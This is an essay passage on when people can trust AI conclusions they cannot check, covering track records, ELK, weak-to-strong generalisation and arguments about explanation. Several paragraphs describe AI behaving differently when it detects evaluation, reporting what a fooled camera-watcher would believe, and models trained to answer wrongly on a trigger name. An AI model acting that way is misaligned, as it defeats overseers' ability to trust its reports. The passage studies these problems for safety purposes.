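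Alpöge does not fully understand his own proof. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why*, he warned that his summary of the parts Claude worked out "might make zero sense", and he expects most of the argument to turn out to be unnecessary once someone finds a simpler route. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous to release a proof in that state. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended him, arguing that the work of understanding could now begin. James Maynard of Oxford was 98 or 99 per cent sure that the proof was right, but said of the hypothesis, "We really wanted to know why it was true."

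Few mathematicians had doubted the hypothesis, so a certificate without an explanation gave them less than they had hoped. An official who only has to decide whether to build an accelerator might be content with a certificate, but "this design will work" isn't a mathematical statement. Lean could check a calculation about the magnets, but somebody would still have to establish that the equations describe the machine.

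### When past accuracy is evidence

Where no such check exists, a judge may rely on how often the system has been right, as Goldman's novice does with the astronomer. If the questions are alike, and the system has the same small chance of error on each, independent of the others, then a system with an error rate of 3/*n* would answer *n* questions in a row correctly only about 5 per cent of the time. A run of *n* right answers therefore makes a higher error rate unlikely. For example, 300 right answers in a row suggest an error rate of at most 1 per cent. To show a rate of at most one in 10,000, the judge would need a run of 30,000, and nobody will ever have a run that long for particle accelerators.

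New questions may also differ from the old ones. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) describes a study of 758 business consultants in which help from GPT-4 improved individual performance on product innovation by 40 per cent. On business problems that depended on context the model lacked, consultants who used it did 23 per cent worse than those who didn't. Someone who relied on GPT-4's excellent record on the first kind of task would have been badly misled about the second.

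A system's errors often can't all be counted, because some outcomes are unknown. Suppose a parole board follows a system's advice to release 600 of 1,000 prisoners, and 30 of the 600 reoffend. The error rate among those released is 5 per cent, but the other 400 stayed in prison, so the record can't show how many of them could have been released without reoffending. Similarly, OpenAI withdrew or revised 17 of its 722 manuscripts within a day, but this 2 per cent counts only the errors that somebody had found, in papers that few people had read.

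A system's track record can also mislead if the system behaves differently when people are going to check. Random checks can help if the system can't predict them, but the checker has to be able to recognise a fault, and the check has to look like ordinary use. If the system can tell when it is being evaluated, even a million successes show only how it behaves during evaluations.

### Using what a model has learned from data

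The expert in Barnes and Christiano's account has rules of thumb that she can't defend step by step to a layperson. An AI system may have learned millions of such rules. AI safety researchers have proposed several ways to use this knowledge without simply trusting the system's track record.

Christiano's *Learning the prior* (2020) tries to bring human judgement into how a system generalises. Suppose a network learns to recognise huskies from photographs in which every husky stands on snow. It may have learned to recognise snow, and its record on similar photographs would be perfect. Christiano would have a model search for a written note *z* that people find plausible and that helps them predict the known labels. The search looks for the highest value of

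log Pr(*z*) + Σ log Pr(*yᵢ* given *xᵢ* and *z*)

Here each *xᵢ* is a photograph, *yᵢ* is its label, and both probabilities are human judgements. The notes "huskies are dogs on snow" and "huskies have pointed ears and thick fur" might fit the labels equally well. If people consider the second 100 times as plausible a description of a breed, the method selects that note. People then use it to label a photograph taken on grass, and another model learns to imitate their labels. For a hard subject, the note could contain more text than any library, so people would need debate or amplification to use it, and they could face obfuscated arguments again. The method is still more a proposal than a tested technique.

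In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu ask how to make a model report what it knows. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond and can predict what the cameras will show. If a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of a camera, people see nothing wrong, though the AI may have worked out what happened. Developers could train it to answer "Is the diamond there?" using cases where people know the truth. But in those cases the AI could do equally well by answering truthfully or by answering as a person watching the cameras would. The two strategies give different answers only when people are fooled, which is when the answer matters. The report considers many training methods and finds a possible way for each to fail.

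Researchers have made some progress on easier versions of this problem. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to give wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question, then looked for the right answers in the models' internal activity. Their best method recovered 89 per cent of the difference in performance between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75 per cent on questions harder than those used to train it. But they had planted the errors and knew the right answers. Errors that nobody planted may be harder to find, as they were for the detector that Wen and colleagues tried.

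*Weak-to-strong generalisation* tests whether a capable model can learn the right task from a supervisor who makes mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) trained GPT-4 on labels from a model of about GPT-2's ability. They measured how far this closed the gap in performance between the weak supervisor and GPT-4 trained on true labels. Kenton and colleagues later used a similar measure for debate. On language tasks, a method that encouraged GPT-4 to keep its own confident answers brought it close to the level of GPT-3.5. GPT-4 trained on the weak labels did much less well at predicting which chatbot replies people prefer.

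It is encouraging that GPT-4 outperformed its teacher, but the team could measure this only because they had the true answers. GPT-4 had also been trained on a great deal of human writing about such tasks, so it may have needed only a hint about which task it was doing. Neither this experiment nor the work on latent knowledge yet lets a judge confirm that a model's answer is truthful when nobody can check it.

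### Whether accuracy is enough

Some philosophers think that a good enough track record makes explanations unnecessary, even when mistakes can do serious harm. Alex London argued in 2019 that medicine has often used treatments without knowing why they work, and that preferring an explainable system to a more accurate one would harm patients. Durán and Jongsma hold that a doctor can be justified in trusting the chemotherapy dose that a reliable system recommends, but their standard includes more than test scores. A program that rates people's criminality from photos of their faces would fail it however well it scored, because experts know that faces don't indicate criminality.

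Buijsman's reply also appeals to outcomes. In most high-risk uses a person makes the final decision, so outcomes for patients and applicants depend on how accurate the person and the system are together. He cites an experiment in which people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews. They were right 55.5 per cent of the time alone and 53.9 per cent with advice from a system that was 86 per cent accurate, because they kept their own answer in 72 per cent of disagreements. People can also rely too much on a system. Among 181 professional recruiters, those helped by an 85 per cent accurate system did worse than those helped by a 75 per cent accurate one, and put in less effort.

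This shows that a person can fail to benefit from an accurate system's advice. It doesn't show that explanations would fix the problem, and Buijsman reports that common kinds, such as scores for how much each factor mattered, make little or no difference. In a few studies, explanations designed to make the answer easier to check did reduce overreliance, which agrees with Fok and Weld's thesis. But anyone who had always copied the advice about hotel reviews would have been right 86 per cent of the time, so the experiment could equally support taking the person out of the decision.

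Buijsman's argument about correcting mistakes is a better answer to this. A patient who is denied a treatment can dispute a wrong blood test result if she knows which data the system used. If the data are right but the reasoning is bad, she can't dispute the reasoning unless someone can tell her what it was. Developers also find it harder to repair a fault they can't explain. Buijsman adds reasons that don't depend on outcomes, such as people's interest in being able to present their own case.

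His claim is about whether people should use a system, and he takes no position on whether believing its outputs requires an explanation. A judge might therefore have good reason to believe a conclusion and also good reason not to let the system decide. He also grants that if an opaque system produces better results despite all these difficulties, the argument from outcomes no longer counts against it.

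His remedy is to require people to explain the decision rather than the system. They would avoid systems whose output is nearly the decision itself, such as a diagnosis for a doctor to approve, and use AI to support decisions they can explain without referring to it. A doctor might let a system point out a shadow on a scan, then order a biopsy for reasons she can explain herself. This works when the person can complete the argument for the decision once the system has shown her where to look. The official with the accelerator design can't do that, so under this rule she would have to reject the design.
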